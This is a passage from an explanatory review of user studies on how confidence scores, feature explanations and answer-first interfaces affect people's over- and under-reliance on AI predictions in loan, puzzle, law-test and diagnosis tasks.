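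This may help explain a 2020 result. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, compared confidence scores with feature attributions in a task where people predicted others' incomes. According to Cau and Spano's *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (2025), people followed the AI more often when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that the scores made their decisions more accurate. Cau and Spano also cite the experiment as consistent with their own finding that feature-based explanations may not improve accuracy.

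In an experiment at the University of Cagliari, 288 online participants each decided whether to approve eight loans. One group worked without the AI. Everyone else saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and a statement that the AI was 83% accurate. One of these groups also saw SHAP values, and three others saw different kinds of explanation.

Participants' odds of agreeing with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. SHAP did not significantly improve accuracy at the researchers' chosen threshold (p = 0.035, with 0.01 required), and a follow-up analysis found no significant differences between the groups. Overall, participants ranked the explanation as more important than the information about the AI, but they reversed this order for confident predictions.

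The experiment also shows how a confidence score can mislead. The AI was right on only five of the eight loans, and its scores did not reliably match its chance of being right. Participants tended to follow wrong predictions when confidence was high and reject right ones when it was low. Every group with AI saw the score, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have caught more or fewer errors without the score.

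*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalyzed data from this experiment and a similar one on job applications, looking at cases in which the AI was both wrong and unsure. It compared SHAP-style explanations with rules or summaries of how the model worked. Among people who did not much enjoy effortful thinking, overreliance was lower with SHAP-style explanations (11%, versus about 28% with the rules or summaries). Among those who did enjoy it, overreliance was higher with SHAP-style explanations (24% versus 17%).

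The evidence that thoughtful people talk themselves into believing a wrong prediction is weak. The analysis covers only 133 decisions, the difference between people who enjoyed effortful thinking and those who did not was barely significant (p = 0.041), and nobody saw the prediction without an explanation. The published statistical model also implies much higher overreliance in the job task than the reported percentages do, about 81% and 62% for the people who did not enjoy effortful thinking, although the direction of the difference is the same.

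### When explanations beat confidence scores

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), who also ran the three-step puzzle experiment described earlier, make a more direct comparison in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. In a further experiment, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, solved ten visual puzzles each. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability it gave to each possible answer corrected 37.5%.

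Those percentages correspond to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80 in each group. The gap is large, but correction rates did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI (p = 0.055), and neither did their overall accuracy. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so some of the gap could reflect which puzzles each model got wrong. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", but the researchers dropped that title in an August revision.

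The probabilities may have helped in a way that a single confidence score would not. They covered every answer, so someone who doubted the AI's choice could see which answer had the next-highest probability. A yes-or-no loan decision has only one alternative, so showing both probabilities would add nothing.

Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other people ten questions each from the American law-school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong on four. This time, written explanations did best.

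| What people saw | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations accepted more correct predictions and corrected more wrong ones than people who saw only the prediction. If the explanations had merely made the predictions more persuasive, people would have corrected fewer errors. The gain in accuracy is well supported, but the evidence that people caught more errors is less certain because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for both outcomes, and one of them may be a copying mistake. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a rise in corrected errors of 5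 to 35 percentage points, and the true range is wider because each person answered several questions.

This is some of the best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. It also fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, since a reader can check an explanation of a logical argument against the passage on the screen. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check, although the two experiments also used different AI models and participants.

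A written version of a SHAP chart would probably not have the same benefit. It might be easier to read, but it would give the loan officer no new evidence about whether the applicant will repay. The problem with SHAP therefore seems to be mostly what it explains, rather than the bar chart format.

### Making people think first

Forced reflection changes when people see the AI's advice or what they must do before accepting it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made some people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation and made others wait for it. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

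This suggests that people can catch more errors when the interface makes them engage with the task. It does not show that the explanations helped, because people who answer before seeing any advice might catch more errors even without an explanation. To separate the effects of reflection and explanations, an experiment would also need to test forced reflection with a prediction but no explanation.

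In both the logic-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues and the dermatology study, the AI's errors misled people less when they answered before seeing its advice.

Forced reflection does not always reduce overreliance. Cau and Spano report that in their earlier experiment, where people saw an explanation only if they asked for it, no type of explanation significantly reduced overreliance. They also cite several studies in which researchers warn that asking people for their own answer first may improve results by making them agree with the AI more, even when it is wrong, rather than by making them think more critically.

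Delaying the advice can also make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a view, but helped very little afterwards. A physician who has already settled on a diagnosis may reject good advice along with bad.

If a model is right 80% of the time, a 2.5-point rise in underreliance cancels the accuracy gained from a 10-point fall in overreliance. A fraud team might still accept this trade-off because missed fraud costs it far more than declined purchases.

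Answering first also takes longer. With timers on the screen, it added 14 seconds per puzzle in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. At that rate, an analyst with 300 cases would need another 70 minutes.

A bank could save time by asking officers for a first answer only when the model's confidence is low, but they would still accept errors the model made with high confidence. In the closest test of this idea, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time on cases where the AI's confidence was low, and the extra time alone made little difference.
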